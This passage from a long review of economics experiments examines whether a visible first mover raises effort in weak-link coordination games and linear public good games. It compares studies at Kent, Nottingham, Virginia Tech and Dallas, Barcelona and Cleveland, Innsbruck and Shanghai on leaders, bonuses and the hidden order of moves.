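Cartwright and colleagues argue that first movers were more at fault than followers, because followers responded to high first moves but first movers didn't make enough of them. About a third of first moves were 7s and about a quarter were 1s. The average first move was between 4.3 and 4.4, barely above the average of 4.2 in groups of three whose players chose simultaneously.

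In the University of Kent's *Workplace leaders need to set good example to inspire others* (2013), Edward Cartwright says it was surprising that leadership in itself did not increase average effort. That claim goes further than the article's figures, which imply an average effort of about 3.8 with a random first mover and 4.0 with a volunteer, compared with 3.0 in simultaneous groups of four. First movers were not especially timid compared with other players, since people in simultaneous groups of four chose 7 only 8 percent of the time.

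They also had good reason to be careful. A random first mover who chose 7 earned 0.64 on average, less than the 0.70 guaranteed by choosing 1. That average implies a group minimum of about 3.7, just short of the 4 needed to match the safe choice, even though followers' choices averaged 5.24 after such a move. Volunteers who chose 7 did better, earning 0.82 on average. Across both kinds of first mover, choosing 7 earned about 0.73, hardly more than the safe choice.

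Cartwright accepts this, saying in the university's statement that "choosing low effort was the safe option". In groups with a random first mover, followers averaged 0.81 after a first move of 7 and 0.65 after a 1, so a high first move benefited the other three players, while the one who took the risk lost.

If every first mover had chosen 7 and followers had responded as they did to the actual 7s, the average payoff per player would have risen from 0.80 to about 0.92 with volunteers, but only from 0.74 to 0.77 with randomly chosen first movers. Even these estimates may be too high, because first movers probably chose 7 more often in groups that were already doing well. So followers were a large part of the problem, at least when first movers were chosen at random, because one reluctant follower out of three was enough to waste a 7.

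The calculation leaves out any effect on later rounds, which could be large. Cartwright and colleagues' regression predicts that after a first-round minimum of 1, repeated first moves of 7 would bring followers up to 7 by the third or fourth round. That seems too optimistic, because in some groups the minimum stayed at 1 throughout even though first movers chose 7 several times. In round 10, followers in groups whose minimum had ever been 1 still chose an average of only 4.81 after a first move of 7.

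First movers also had less reason than a permanent first mover to risk high effort in the hope of better later rounds. When the computer picked first movers at random, each had a one in four chance of being picked again for the next round, and a different first mover might choose 1 and undo the attempt.

The payoffs seem more to blame than either the first movers or the followers. First movers held back because they couldn't rely on all three followers, and a follower who doubted the other two had the same reason to hold back. Dong and colleagues, who used harsher payoffs, mainly blamed the followers. Cartwright suggests rewarding team leaders for their individual performance rather than the team's, so that they don't lose out when someone lets them down, but the experiment did not test this.

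### Volunteers

Cartwright and colleagues found no significant difference between volunteers and first movers picked at random. Volunteers' groups earned somewhat more, but with 24 groups of each kind the experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage. They suggest that many people who believe in leading by example wait for someone else to do it, as their model allows, and that whoever moves first may choose a low number. Random selection sometimes makes one of the people who would have waited go first.

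Gillet, Cartwright and van Vugt (2010), in *Selfish or servant leadership*, report an earlier experiment with 80 students at Kent in which all first movers were volunteers. Somebody volunteered in every round, although first movers earned less on average (0.72) than followers (0.78). After playing, but before learning their earnings, the students answered questions about dividing money with a stranger. Those who mostly chose equal shares had led in about three rounds in ten, compared with one in ten for those who mostly favoured themselves.

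## Does a first mover do more in a weak-link game than in a linear public good?

Followers in the Kent experiment chose higher efforts after high first moves, but the weak-link payoffs may have contributed little to this. People often copy a generous example even in a linear public good game, where each player earns most by giving nothing. An experiment would have to run both games with the same kind of first mover to measure how much the payoffs matter.

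Few experiments have compared a first mover's effect across games like these, according to *Effective leadership across economic contexts* (Cooper, d'Adda and Weber, 2024). The closest to a direct test is an experiment by Sahin, Eckel and Komai (2015).

### The same prices in both games

Sahin and colleagues recruited 480 students at Virginia Tech and the University of Texas at Dallas and put them in groups of six. Each group stayed together for 20 rounds and played only one of the two games, with choices from 0 to 9. Some groups had no leader and chose simultaneously. Some had a first mover whose choice the others saw before choosing. In the rest, a leader privately suggested a number to each member, and then all six chose at the same time. The leader was the group's highest scorer on ten trivia questions, and the other members knew this.

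Each step up cost a player 2.5 cents in both games. The payoffs, in cents, were

weak-link game: 12.5 × (group minimum) − 2.5 × (own effort)

linear game: 12.5 × (average contribution) − 2.5 × (own contribution)

If all six players choose the same number, the two games pay the same, up to 90 cents a round when everyone chooses 9. The payoffs differ when one player chooses less than the others.

The benefit-cost ratio in the weak-link game is 5, which is more favourable than the ratio of 2 under the standard payoffs, so if a first mover can help a group of six at all, it should be under payoffs like these. A first mover who chooses 9 instead of 0 gains 90 cents if all five followers match and loses 22.5 cents if any of them chooses 0. The first mover therefore breaks even if there is a one in five chance that all five match, which means about a 72 percent chance for each follower if they decide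 independently. The potential rule selects the lowest effort for six simultaneous players, because six is more than 5, but five followers are exactly at the borderline.

The linear game was also unusually favourable to contributing. Each extra step costs a player 2.5 cents but raises the average by a sixth of a step, which returns about 2.1 cents to that player. That is 83 cents back per dollar contributed, compared with 40 cents in the earlier example of this kind of game. Free-riding still earns more, but a player who contributes nothing instead of 9 steps gains only 3.75 cents a round, or 75 cents over the whole experiment.

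### What the groups did

| | No leader | First mover | Suggestions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in each game | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Weak-link game: average effort | 4.49 | 7.15 | 7.53 |
| Weak-link game: average earnings | $5.87 | $13.83 | $13.23 |
| Linear game: average contribution | 6.14 | 6.67 | 6.63 |
| Linear game: average earnings | $13.23 | $14.13 | $14.05 |

In the weak-link game, a first mover raised average effort by about 2.7 steps and more than doubled earnings. The earnings imply an average group minimum of about 3 without a leader and nearly 7 with a first mover. In the linear game, neither kind of leader made a statistically significant difference.

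The first mover had no effect on effort in the first round of the weak-link game. As at Kent, the difference came later. In Sahin and colleagues' regressions, effort fell by about a tenth of a step per round in groups without a leader and rose slightly in groups with a first mover. First movers chose an average of 6.60 in the first round, while leaders who only made suggestions proposed an average of 8.00. This may be why suggestions appeared to work a little better at the start. Over all 20 rounds, the two kinds of leader did about equally well.

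That is a surprisingly good result for cheap talk. Followers could not see what the leader had suggested to the others, so a suggestion should have been a weaker focal point than a visible first move. But a leader who made suggestions could look up each member's choices in earlier rounds and tailor the next suggestion to that person.

Only eight groups played the weak-link game without a leader, so the exact size of the difference between them and the groups with a first mover is uncertain, although the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002, counting each group once). If one leaderless group with average effort had instead stayed at 9 throughout, the average across the eight would have been more than half a step higher. The trivia contest may also have contributed to the difference, because people may follow a first mover more readily if they think that person has earned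 the role. The experiment had no randomly chosen leaders, so it can't separate this effect from the effect of moving first.

### What a follower gains by undercutting

Suppose the first mover has chosen 9. The table gives one follower's payoff in cents, first if the other four followers also choose 9, and then if one of them chooses 0.

| Follower's choice | Weak-link, the rest at 9 | Weak-link, one at 0 | Linear, the rest at 9 | Linear, one at 0 |
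|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90.0 | −22.5 | 90.0 | 71.3 |
| 8 | 80.0 | −20.0 | 90.4 | 71.7 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.8 | 75.0 |

In the weak-link game, a follower who goes one step below the first mover earns 10 cents less if the other followers all match the first mover. So even a selfish follower will want to match, as long as they are confident that the others will.

In the linear game, a follower always earns more by contributing less than the first mover, so a follower who matches the first mover must have some motive other than money, such as fairness. Many people have such a motive, and economists call them conditional cooperators because they are willing to contribute if others do.

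The followers' choices fit this account. First movers chose almost the same average in both games, 7.67 in the weak-link game and 7.74 in the linear one. Followers averaged 7.21 in the weak-link game, not significantly below the first movers, but 6.35 in the linear game, which was significantly below them (p = 0.009). The weak-link figures are slightly inconsistent, since the overall average of 7.15 is below both the first movers' and the followers' averages, but the discrepancy is too small to matter here.

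Weak-link followers also tended to lower their effort after finding that they had chosen more than the group minimum. In the linear game, players who had given more than the average showed no such tendency. This difference makes sense, because the extra effort is wasted only in the weak-link game. First movers in the weak-link game did not lower their effort after exceeding the minimum, which may have helped keep their groups' effort high.

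### Did leading by example fail in the linear game?

These results are better evidence that a first mover helps when followers need to coordinate than that one is useless when they need to make a sacrifice. In the linear half of the experiment, free-riding was worth so little that contributions started at about 7 out of 9 even without a leader, and they hardly declined over 20 rounds. Sahin and colleagues say that this left leaders little room to raise contributions, and Cooper and colleagues repeat the warning.

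The linear game left less room for contributions to rise, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. Groups without a leader could have risen by another 4.51 steps in the weak-link game and 2.86 in the linear game. The first mover achieved 59 percent of the possible rise in the weak-link game and 19 percent in the linear game. But the last few steps may be the hardest in a linear game, because the people still holding back are probably the least willing to give. Sahin and colleagues also tested for an effect in each game separately, and a significant result in one and an insignificant result in the other do not establish that the two effects differ.

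There is much more evidence on linear games alone. Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2023), in *Leading-by-example*, pooled the individual choices from 14 experiments, including the linear half of this one. They looked for experiments in which groups stayed together and the first mover had not volunteered. Eleven of the 14 also had groups without a first mover, which gave 369 groups for the main comparison.

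On average, players contributed 38 percent of what they were given in groups without a first mover and 51 percent in groups with one. The first mover's estimated effect is 11 to 13 percentage points, depending on which other variables the regression includes, and it did not fade in later rounds. So leading by example usually works in linear games, even though a selfish follower would ignore it.

Leading by example works only partly in a linear public good. First movers gave 60 percent and followers gave 48 percent. For each extra unit a first mover gave, followers gave about 0.7 of a unit more. Some of that 0.7 may come from first movers adjusting to their followers over the rounds, so it probably overstates the influence of the first move. First movers also earned less than their followers, which researchers call the leader's curse.

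In the parallel experiment, Eisenkopf and Kölpin found an effect of about 5 percentage points in the linear game, excluding two groups with unclear roles. The spread between groups suggests a plausible range of roughly −4 to +14 points, so the apparent failure is compatible with either no effect or the average effect in the pooled data.

The other linear experiments also suggest that a first mover raises contributions less when groups already give a lot. Eisenkopf and Kölpin list average contributions for twelve comparisons between groups with and without a first mover. In eight, the groups without a first mover gave about 40 percent or less, and the groups with one gave more in seven of those eight. In the other four, the groups without a first mover gave over half, and the groups with one gave more only in Sahin and colleagues' experiment. One of the remaining three also used groups of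 six, and contributions there were 77 percent without a first mover and 73 percent with one. Chance could produce some of this pattern, since any first mover looks less effective when the comparison group happens to give a lot.

Eisenkopf and Kölpin's pooled analysis records the return in Sahin and colleagues' linear game as 0.2, but it should be 0.83. A contribution of one step returned about 0.2 experimental dollars to each player but cost only 0.25 experimental dollars. The error could distort their estimates of how the return affects giving. It has little effect on the main result, because the first mover's effect is still 11 points when they compare groups only within the same experiment.

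### How much more does a first mover do?

On the same percentage scale, the first mover's effect in Sahin and colleagues' weak-link game was about 30 points, well over twice the pooled effect in linear games. But in that game the cost of effort was low and the group had reason to respect the leader. At Kent, where the benefit-cost ratio was 2 and the first mover could change every round, average effort rose by only 13 to 17 percent of the available range, hardly more than the average effect in linear games. Changing the first mover may be part of the reason, since contributions in the pooled linear data were lower in groups where the role rotated.

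Average effort is also a misleading way to compare the two games, because a partial response affects the first mover's payoff differently in each. Suppose a first mover has three followers, and two of them match an increase in full while the third doesn't respond at all. The average response is two thirds, close to the 0.7 in the pooled data. In a linear game where each dollar contributed pays every player 40 cents, the first mover gets back $1.20 for each extra dollar, with 40 cents coming from their own contribution and 80 cents from the two who followed. In a weak-link game, if the third follower was already at the group minimum, the minimum doesn't move and the first mover loses the full cost of the extra effort.

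Weak-link payoffs give followers a better reason to follow than linear public-good payoffs do, but they also make the first mover depend on the least willing follower. A first mover can therefore do more in a weak-link game if nearly everyone responds, but less if even one person is sure to hold out.

Cooper and colleagues found a similar contrast with leaders who only sent messages. Three workers did the same production task under different pay schemes. A fourth participant, the leader, always benefited from higher output and either could or could not write to them. Letting the leader write raised output substantially when the lowest output determined everyone's pay, but not when the workers shared the revenue equally or competed for a prize. The result supports the idea that weak-link pay makes people easier to lead, but it does not test the effect of a visible first move, because these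 leaders did none of the work.

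## Can a first mover rescue a group already stuck at low effort?

At Kent, groups with a first mover had one from the start, and about a third of those that fell to the lowest effort later climbed back up. At the University of Nottingham, Dong and colleagues gave a leader to groups that had already played ten rounds without one. None of the groups stuck at the lowest effort had escaped by the end.

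### A leader early or late

The experiment had 252 students in 63 groups of four, and each group stayed together for 20 rounds. The payoffs were the harsher ones described earlier, with efforts from 0 to 40, a benefit-cost ratio of 1.2 and a guaranteed 200 points for anyone who chose 0. Some groups had a first mover. In others, the leader only suggested an effort before all four players chose at the same time. Leaders were chosen at random and kept the role for ten rounds.

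| Groups | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | No leader | First mover |
| 15 | No leader | Suggestions |
| 14 | First mover | No leader |
| 14 | Suggestions | No leader |
| 5 | No leader | No leader |

The students received the instructions for the second ten rounds only when those rounds began, so nobody could hold back earlier in the hope of getting a leader later. After each round they saw all four efforts sorted from highest to lowest, which showed how many people had chosen 0 but not who.

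Under the strategy method, each follower entered five efforts, one for each choice the first mover could make, before learning the first move. The computer used the one that matched the actual choice. Researchers can therefore work out what would have happened after first moves that nobody made. People may respond differently to a list of possible first moves than to a real one, but two sessions in which followers responded after seeing the first move gave similar results.

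### What happened to the stuck groups

After ten rounds without a leader, the group minimum was zero in 32 of 35 groups. Thirteen of the 32 then got a first mover, 14 got a leader who made suggestions, and five continued without a leader. In round 20 the minimum was still zero in all 32. The three groups that had settled above zero also stayed at the same minimum.

In round 11, 48 of the 108 players in stuck groups with a new leader raised their effort, and average effort in the groups with a first mover reached 15.6. Part of this increase was probably a restart effect, since people often make a fresh attempt after any break in play. Effort also rose in the control groups, but by less. The difference was statistically significant in a regression (p = 0.033), though the comparison rests on only five control groups. But the group minimum hardly moved, the players who chose low effort earned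 the most, and effort soon declined again.

The experiment rules out a reliable rescue under these payoffs, but not an occasional one. The "none of 32" result describes only round 20, and at least one group must have raised its minimum above zero for a while, because the average minimum rose a little in round 11. Also, only 13 of the stuck groups had a first mover. If a first mover gave such groups a one in five chance of a lasting escape, all 13 would still fail about 5 percent of the time.

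### What a first mover did in new groups

By round 10, 5 of the 14 groups that began with a first mover were above zero, compared with 3 of the 35 groups that had played without one. If a first mover made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large only about 3 times in 100.

In round 1, the average group minimum across both kinds of leader was 10.7, about twice the 5.1 in groups without one. The first movers did not start high, choosing 21.4 on average, compared with 19.8 for their followers and 20.1 for players without a leader. But followers' choices tended to rise and fall with their own leader's, so less effort was wasted. The same seems to have happened in the first round at Kent. At Nottingham, the average minimum stayed near 10 after round 1 for as long as the groups had a leader.

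Most of the advantage disappeared once the groups no longer had a leader. Counting both kinds of leader, nine groups were above zero in round 10. Six still were in round 11, the first round without a leader, and five in round 20. Dong and colleagues conclude that leadership had no lasting effect, because effort in these later rounds did not differ significantly from effort in groups that had never had a leader. That is fair for the averages, but more than half of the groups that had risen above zero stayed there through ten rounds without a leader.

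Leadership also did not raise the students' earnings by a statistically significant amount. Groups that had a leader at some point earned 191.2 points per player per round, compared with 182.9 in the control groups. Both figures are below the 200 points that a player could secure by choosing 0 every time.

First movers and leaders who made suggestions were about equally effective. Followers responded more strongly to a first move than to a suggestion of the same size, as Dong and colleagues had predicted from theory, but leaders suggested more effort than first movers chose. In new groups, the average suggestion in round 1 was 30, although these leaders then chose an average of only 21.4 themselves. Over the whole experiment, leaders who suggested positive effort chose less than they had suggested about 44 percent of the time.

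### One unwilling follower is enough

Most followers either chose at least as much as the leader at every level or chose zero whatever the leader did. The first strategy was initially more common, but the share who always chose zero grew in every version of the experiment. In stuck groups whose leader made suggestions, the share of followers who would have answered a suggestion of 40 with zero rose from about 30 percent in round 11 to about 75 percent by round 20.

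Even the lower of these figures is too high for a first mover to break even in a single round of a weak-link game. The first mover needs a five in six chance that none of the three followers is someone who always chooses zero. If groups form at random, that chance is only 34 percent when 30 percent of followers always choose zero, and 73 percent when 10 percent do. The share of such followers would have to be below 6 percent.

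The followers' strategies suggest that ten bad rounds had not destroyed people's willingness to follow, at least when the group then got a first mover. When a first mover arrived in round 11, the share of matchers was slightly higher than in round 1 of the groups that began with one. The gap between groups with early and late first movers developed over the following rounds. From the outset, a few more followers in the late groups chose zero whatever the first mover did, although that difference was not significant. Everybody could see the zeros in the sorted list, and the more zeros a follower had seen in one round, the more likely they were to choose zero in the next regardless of the first move.

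So a history of low effort seems to hurt a group through a few people who have given up, whose choices then discourage the rest. If that is right, a first mover has to persuade those few quickly, and the average follower's willingness to raise effort matters less.

### Could the leaders have done better?

Because the followers had written down an answer to every possible choice, Dong and colleagues could check whether the leaders had chosen badly. In the first round with a leader, a different choice (or a different suggestion) would have raised the group minimum in 22 of the 58 groups. In 29 of the 58, the leader chose more than the lowest follower and so wasted effort. A group can appear in both counts. For example, if one follower will choose zero unless the first mover chooses 40, a first mover who chooses 20 loses money and misses the chance to lift everyone to the highest effort level.

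The 22 groups are weaker evidence of failed leadership than they may seem, because a leader cannot know in advance what kind of followers they have. Dong and colleagues therefore also calculated what each choice would earn, on average, with three followers drawn at random. Choosing zero was best for both first movers and leaders who made suggestions, in new groups and in stuck ones. It was also best for followers. A follower who saw a first move of 40 and matched it could expect less than 200 points, because either of the other two followers might choose a lower number.

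These findings are consistent because the gains in the minority of groups where the minimum rises do not offset the losses in the others, and a first mover who chose 40 gains little when the minimum rises from 0 to 10.

The calculation leaves out later rounds, and a patient first mover would accept worse odds for the sake of those rounds. But followers became less responsive as the rounds went by, so a first mover who meant to try had to do it early. The data show that a high first move was a bad bet for the round in which it was made, but it is less clear whether it was still a bad bet once later rounds are counted.

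### Why did some groups recover at Kent?

The contrast with the recoveries that Cartwright and colleagues found looks stark until one compares how the two experiments worked.

| | Kent | Nottingham, stuck groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit-cost ratio | 2 | 1.2 |
| First mover | Chosen again each round | Same person for ten rounds |
| What players saw afterwards | Group minimum | All four efforts, without names |
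| "Stuck" | At the lowest effort in any one round | At the lowest effort after ten rounds without a leader |
| "Recovered" | At 5 or more in any later round | Above the lowest effort in round 20 |
| Groups that recovered | 12 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

Differences in definitions explain part of the contrast. The Nottingham groups had already failed for ten rounds, and a brief recovery would not have counted. In this respect the Kent groups are more like the Nottingham groups that began with a first mover. Of those 14 groups, 5 were above the lowest effort in round 10.

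The payoffs probably also matter, since leading was much less risky at Kent. But neither experiment varied the benefit-cost ratio, so this is an inference. A ratio of 2 was not enough by itself, because the groups at Kent whose members chose simultaneously had the same payoffs and almost never recovered.

The effect of keeping the same first mover is harder to predict. If the role changes hands, one timid person can't hold a group down for long, but a permanent first mover has more reason to persist with high effort. In the experiment by Sahin, Eckel and Komai, permanent first movers did well in groups of six at a ratio of 5. Cartwright and colleagues also mention early results from Coelho, Danilov and Irlenbusch, who made the member with the highest test score the permanent first mover in groups of ten. Effort was high from the start and stayed high as long as players could see the previous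 minimum. Having a permanent first mover therefore doesn't in itself prevent high effort, but none of these experiments compared permanent and changing first movers in groups that were already stuck.

Nottingham's fuller feedback should, if anything, have made a rescue more likely there. *A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2004 working paper, published 2006) reports that, in a companion experiment, showing players only the minimum effort had little effect on whether groups got stuck but made a rescue substantially less likely once they were. That experiment used higher pay to rescue the groups and had no first mover. With a first mover, fuller feedback could also do harm, since at Nottingham it let followers see how many players had chosen zero effort.

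### A temporary bonus

Under these payoffs, higher pay has the best record of lifting groups out of low effort. Brandts and Cooper ran the same game with students in Barcelona and Cleveland, in fixed groups of four with no first mover. For the first ten rounds, each unit of the group's minimum effort earned every player 6 points, as at Nottingham. The experimenters then raised this bonus to 8, 10 or 14 points in most groups, which increased the benefit-cost ratio from 1.2 to 1.6, 2 or 2.8.

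Thirty-eight groups had a minimum effort of zero when the bonus went up. Ten rounds later, the minimum was above zero in 27 of them, and in 15 all four players were choosing 40. In groups whose bonus stayed at 6, the minimum did not rise.

| | New leader, Nottingham | Higher bonus, Barcelona and Cleveland |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck groups | 27 | 38 |
| Players who raised their effort at once | 44% | 82% |
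| Groups above zero ten rounds later | 0 | 27 |

The size of the bonus did not seem to matter. All four players reached 40 in 8 of the 14 stuck groups given one of the smaller increases, but in only 7 of the 24 given the largest. The potential rule predicts none of these rescues, since all three ratios are well below 4. Brandts and Cooper therefore think the bonus worked mainly as a signal to everyone that it was time to try again.

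A first move is also a public signal, so signaling cannot be the whole difference between a first mover and a higher bonus. A higher bonus also makes the attempt less risky for each player. Even the smallest increase lowered the chance of success a player needed to justify trying from 83 to 63 percent, while a first mover leaves the payoffs unchanged. The signal also has to announce a real change. When the experimenters paused the game and announced that the bonus would stay at 6, average effort rose from 9 to about 16, roughly what a new leader achieved at Nottingham, but fell back to its starting level by the fifth round.

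The bonus groups also had players who acted something like first movers, raising their effort by at least two steps (say, from 0 to 20) as soon as the bonus went up. Brandts and Cooper found at least one in each of the 38 groups. Groups with more of these players tended to end up with a higher minimum, though the relationship just missed statistical significance, and more hesitant players often caught up over the next few rounds. The number of players who raised their effort by any amount did not predict the final minimum. Under such payoffs, a single designated first mover may not be enough to lift a group.

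Ten groups returned to the original bonus after ten rounds at 14 points. Eight of them were above zero effort by then. Four of the eight kept their effort level to the end, including two in which one player lowered their effort and the others kept theirs up until that player raised it again. In the other four, players responded to the first drop by cutting their own effort, and the group settled at a lower level. Brandts and Cooper conclude that a temporary bonus can have a permanent effect, while Dong and colleagues conclude that temporary leadership does not. However, about half of the successful groups kept their effort up in each case, and the results differ more in how many groups succeeded to begin with.

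A longer history of failure weakened the bonus's effect only a little. Players in groups that got the bonus after 20 rounds instead of ten responded just as strongly at first, but those who had raised their effort lost patience sooner when the others were slow to join them.

### People who lead without being asked

Players who choose high effort when their group is low may be trying to lead, or they may just be too optimistic. Telling these apart requires knowing what they expected. In *Leading to Efficient Coordination*, Feri, Gantner and colleagues (2022) asked 248 students in Innsbruck to predict, in every round, the lowest effort among the other three members of their group, and paid them for accuracy in some rounds. The groups stayed together for 30 rounds, and everyone chose at the same time. Efforts ran from 110 to 170, and the benefit-cost ratio switched between 2 and 10 every ten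 rounds.

In the first five rounds, players chose between 6 and 10 units more than the minimum they expected from the others. By the last five rounds, the gap was below 1 unit. Their forecasts were accurate on average, so they weren't choosing high numbers out of optimism. Feri and colleagues think many of them accepted a small loss to encourage the group to choose higher numbers.

Some of the gap arises because players are unsure about their forecasts. At a ratio of 10, one more unit of effort is worth its cost if there is at least a 10 percent chance that all the others will go that high, so even a player with no wish to lead should choose well above their forecast. At a ratio of 2, the chance must be at least 50 percent, so uncertainty gives players much less reason to exceed their forecasts. Yet groups that began at a ratio of 2 also exceeded theirs, by 7.9 units if they saw everyone's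 efforts and by 5.6 if they saw only the minimum, which is better evidence of deliberate leading.

Players who said they trusted strangers chose effort further above their forecasts, as did players who scored well on a short test of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Risk aversion made no clear difference. The experiment had no first movers, but if the same pattern holds for them, a group might do better to look for someone trusting than someone willing to take risks.

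In groups that started at a ratio of 10, the minimum effort rose by 12 units within the first ten rounds when players saw everyone's effort, but by fewer than 4 when they saw only the minimum. When a group learns only its lowest effort, the others can't see that one player has gone high. A first mover avoids this problem because everyone sees their choice.

The Innsbruck groups also kept most of what they gained from a temporary improvement in payoffs. In groups that began at a ratio of 2, the average minimum was between 133 and 140 towards the end of the first ten rounds. It rose above 150 when the cost of effort fell and stayed there after the cost went back up. This supports Brandts and Cooper on how long the gains last, but it is weaker evidence on rescuing a stuck group, because the average group had been near the middle of the range, not at the bottom. Feri and colleagues also cite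 an experiment by Hamman, Rick and Weber in which players earned a bonus only if the minimum passed a threshold, and effort stayed high only while the bonus lasted.

### Managers and messages

Someone outside the group can also try to rescue it. In *Are experienced managers experts at overcoming coordination failure?*, Cooper (2006) had undergraduates and executive business students try to raise a stuck group's effort with bonuses or messages. The executive students had at least ten years of work experience and five as supervisors, and they succeeded significantly faster than the undergraduates. They were more likely to send the kind of message that also worked best for the undergraduates, but they did not offer better bonuses.

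These managers had no effort of their own at stake, so we can learn little from the result about whether an experienced first mover would do better than a randomly chosen student. The result does suggest that the failure of suggestions at Nottingham is not evidence against talk in general. The leaders there could send only a number, and Dong and colleagues note that leaders who could write freely have raised effort under the same payoffs. A first mover who could also explain what they were doing, or who was introduced along with a small bonus, might succeed where a silent one failed, but none of these experiments tested either combination on a stuck group.

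## Does moving first help if nobody sees the move?

In the first-mover experiments described so far, the first mover chose before the others, and the others saw the choice. Either the order or the visibility could have raised effort. To separate the two, an experimenter can have players choose in a fixed order but hide the earlier choices until the round is over.

In standard game theory, the order of hidden choices makes no difference, a principle that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A player who can't see an earlier choice can't respond to it, and so faces the same decision as if everyone had chosen at once. In the standard weak-link game, it therefore remains an equilibrium for everyone to choose the same effort level, whichever of the seven levels that is.

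Colin Camerer suggested in 1997 that knowing someone has already moved is "cognitively similar to having observed what they did". Economists call this virtual observability. A first mover might choose 7, expecting the others to guess it even though they can't see it, and followers who expect this would choose 7 too.

In *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play*, Capra, Holt and Lin (2025) describe how Camerer and two colleagues turned the idea into a rule. To apply it, one finds the subgame-perfect equilibria of an imaginary game with the same order of moves, in which each player can see the earlier choices. If one of them is also an equilibrium of the real game, the rule predicts that people will play it. Otherwise it predicts that the order has no effect.

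When players choose one at a time, the rule predicts effort 7, because backward induction leads to 7 if moves are visible and everyone choosing 7 is also an equilibrium when moves are hidden. With one first mover and several followers who choose at the same time, the rule makes no specific prediction, because backward induction doesn't give a single answer.

Some early evidence came from the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players want to coordinate but each prefers a different way of doing so. In a 1993 experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues, pairs tended to settle on the first mover's preferred outcome even though the second player couldn't see the first move. But those players may have accepted a convention that whoever goes first gets their way. A weak-link game is a cleaner test of virtual observability because everyone prefers the same outcome, so that convention gives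 nobody a reason to change their effort.

### Three players in turn, with hidden choices

Weber, Camerer and Knez (2004), in *Timing and Virtual Observability in Ultimatum Bargaining and “Weak Link” Coordination Games*, ran this test with groups of three and the standard payoffs. In one version all three chose at once, and in the other they chose in turn without seeing that round's earlier choices. The groups stayed together, the same person went first every round, and players learned one another's choices after each round. According to Li, average effort was about one step higher when players chose in turn. If all three move up a step, each earns ten cents more, a sixth of the difference in earnings between the worst equilibrium and the best. Weber and colleagues conclude that choosing in turn affected behavior, "but not substantially".

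Li repeated the experiment at the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics in 2005, with eight groups of three in each session and ten rounds. He again found a gain of about one step. He then kept the hidden order but drew new groups every round. Average effort started at 3.3 and fell to about 1.2 in the last three rounds. The group minimum rose above 1 in only 2 of 30 cases. He concludes that the gain came from keeping the groups together.

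His explanation is that in a fixed group, the first mover's choice becomes visible one round late. Suppose the first mover chooses 7 in round 1 and the others choose less. The first mover loses money, and the others see this when the round ends. Since the same person will go first again with the same partners, choosing 7 at a loss is a credible sign that they will choose 7 again. When the groups change every round, the people who saw the 7 are mostly playing with someone else in the next round.

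In another version, Li labelled the players first, second and last but had them choose at the same time. With the groups and labels fixed, the gain was as large as before, so nobody had to go first to produce it. Costly signals are probably not the whole explanation either, since people in a fixed group without labels can also choose 7 and let the others see it afterwards. Players may have used the labels to settle who should start and whom to watch. Li mentions this version only briefly and gives no figures for it.

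The random-matching result is weaker evidence than it looks. Only nine people took part, all in one session, so a few pessimists could have lowered everyone's effort. Li also didn't run a weak-link session with random matching and simultaneous choices. Changing partners can lower effort whatever the order of play, so the fall to 1.2 doesn't show that the hidden order had stopped helping. Effort might have fallen even faster if players had chosen simultaneously.

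Li's two-player stag hunt does include the missing comparison. Forty-two students played ten rounds in random pairs, using the payoffs described earlier.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices, hidden order | 9% | 29% | 21% |
| Risky choices, simultaneous | 41% | 8% | 23% |

There is no sign that the order helped. But the sessions differed so much that four could easily be too few to detect a moderate effect. Li's statistical test also treats every choice as independent, although the same 8 to 12 people met repeatedly within each session.

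Cartwright and colleagues cite Weber's and Li's weak-link experiments as leadership by example and mention virtual observability only in a footnote. They note that a first mover at Kent raised efficiency by about as much as the fixed order had in these groups of three. If a hidden first move in a fixed group can raise efficiency that much, some of a visible first mover's apparent influence might come simply from having the role.

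This probably doesn't explain much of what happened at Kent. The role was open again every round, players learned only the group minimum afterwards, and followers' choices rose and fell with the first move even in round 1. The role could matter more in experiments where the same person led throughout, such as the one by Sahin, Eckel and Komai. To measure how much the role contributes, researchers would have to compare groups that can see their permanent first mover's choice with groups that can't.

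### Hidden order without repetition

The experiment by Capra and colleagues avoids Li's objection, because nobody could use one round to send a signal for the next. In late 2025, 108 participants at the Claremont Colleges in California played four games once each and learned the results only at the end. Two of the games were versions of the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each claim an amount between 4 and 8. If the claims differ, both receive the lower amount, plus 1 for the player who claimed it and minus 1 for the other. Since a player always gains by claiming slightly less than the other, the only equilibrium is for both to claim 4.

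The original rule predicts that the order of moves won't matter, because the game has only one equilibrium. Capra and colleagues also tested a broader version, in which first movers act as if the other player could see their claim, even if this leads away from equilibrium. Such a first mover would expect the other player to undercut almost any claim, so would claim 8 to keep the payout high.

Neither prediction was right. First movers claimed less on average than second movers (5.57 against 6.14), and 37 percent of them chose the equilibrium claim of 4, compared with 15 percent of second movers and 26 percent of players who chose simultaneously. First movers also claimed about 0.27 less than they had in the simultaneous version. The evidence for this difference is thin, because the test was one-sided for lower claims (p = 0.041), although the broader theory had predicted higher ones. A two-sided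 test would give a p-value of about 0.08.

The other two games were versions of a trust game, in which an investor decides how much of 4 units to invest and a trustee decides how much to return. The investment goes ahead only if the trustee has chosen to return at least twice the amount invested. An investor who went first and felt observed should have invested everything. But investors put in 1.94 units when they went first and 1.98 when they went second, and trustees' returns hardly changed either.

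Capra and colleagues suggest that going first may make people think harder about strategy. In the traveler's dilemma, careful reasoning leads players down to a claim of 4. It doesn't single out any effort level in a weak-link game, so thinking harder wouldn't necessarily raise effort there. The experiment suggests that the order of moves can change behavior even when it is hidden and the game isn't repeated, but it gives little reason to expect a hidden order to help a group coordinate on high effort.

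### What players see after the round

If Li is right that a high choice in one round can serve as a first move for the next, showing players everyone's effort and not just the minimum should help. Brandts and Cooper (2004) tested this in *Observability and Overcoming Coordination Failure in Organizations*, a companion to their work on bonuses. Players in fixed groups of four chose their effort simultaneously for 30 rounds. Some groups played ten rounds at a benefit-cost ratio of 1.2 and then twenty at 2, while others played twenty at 2 and then ten at 1.2.

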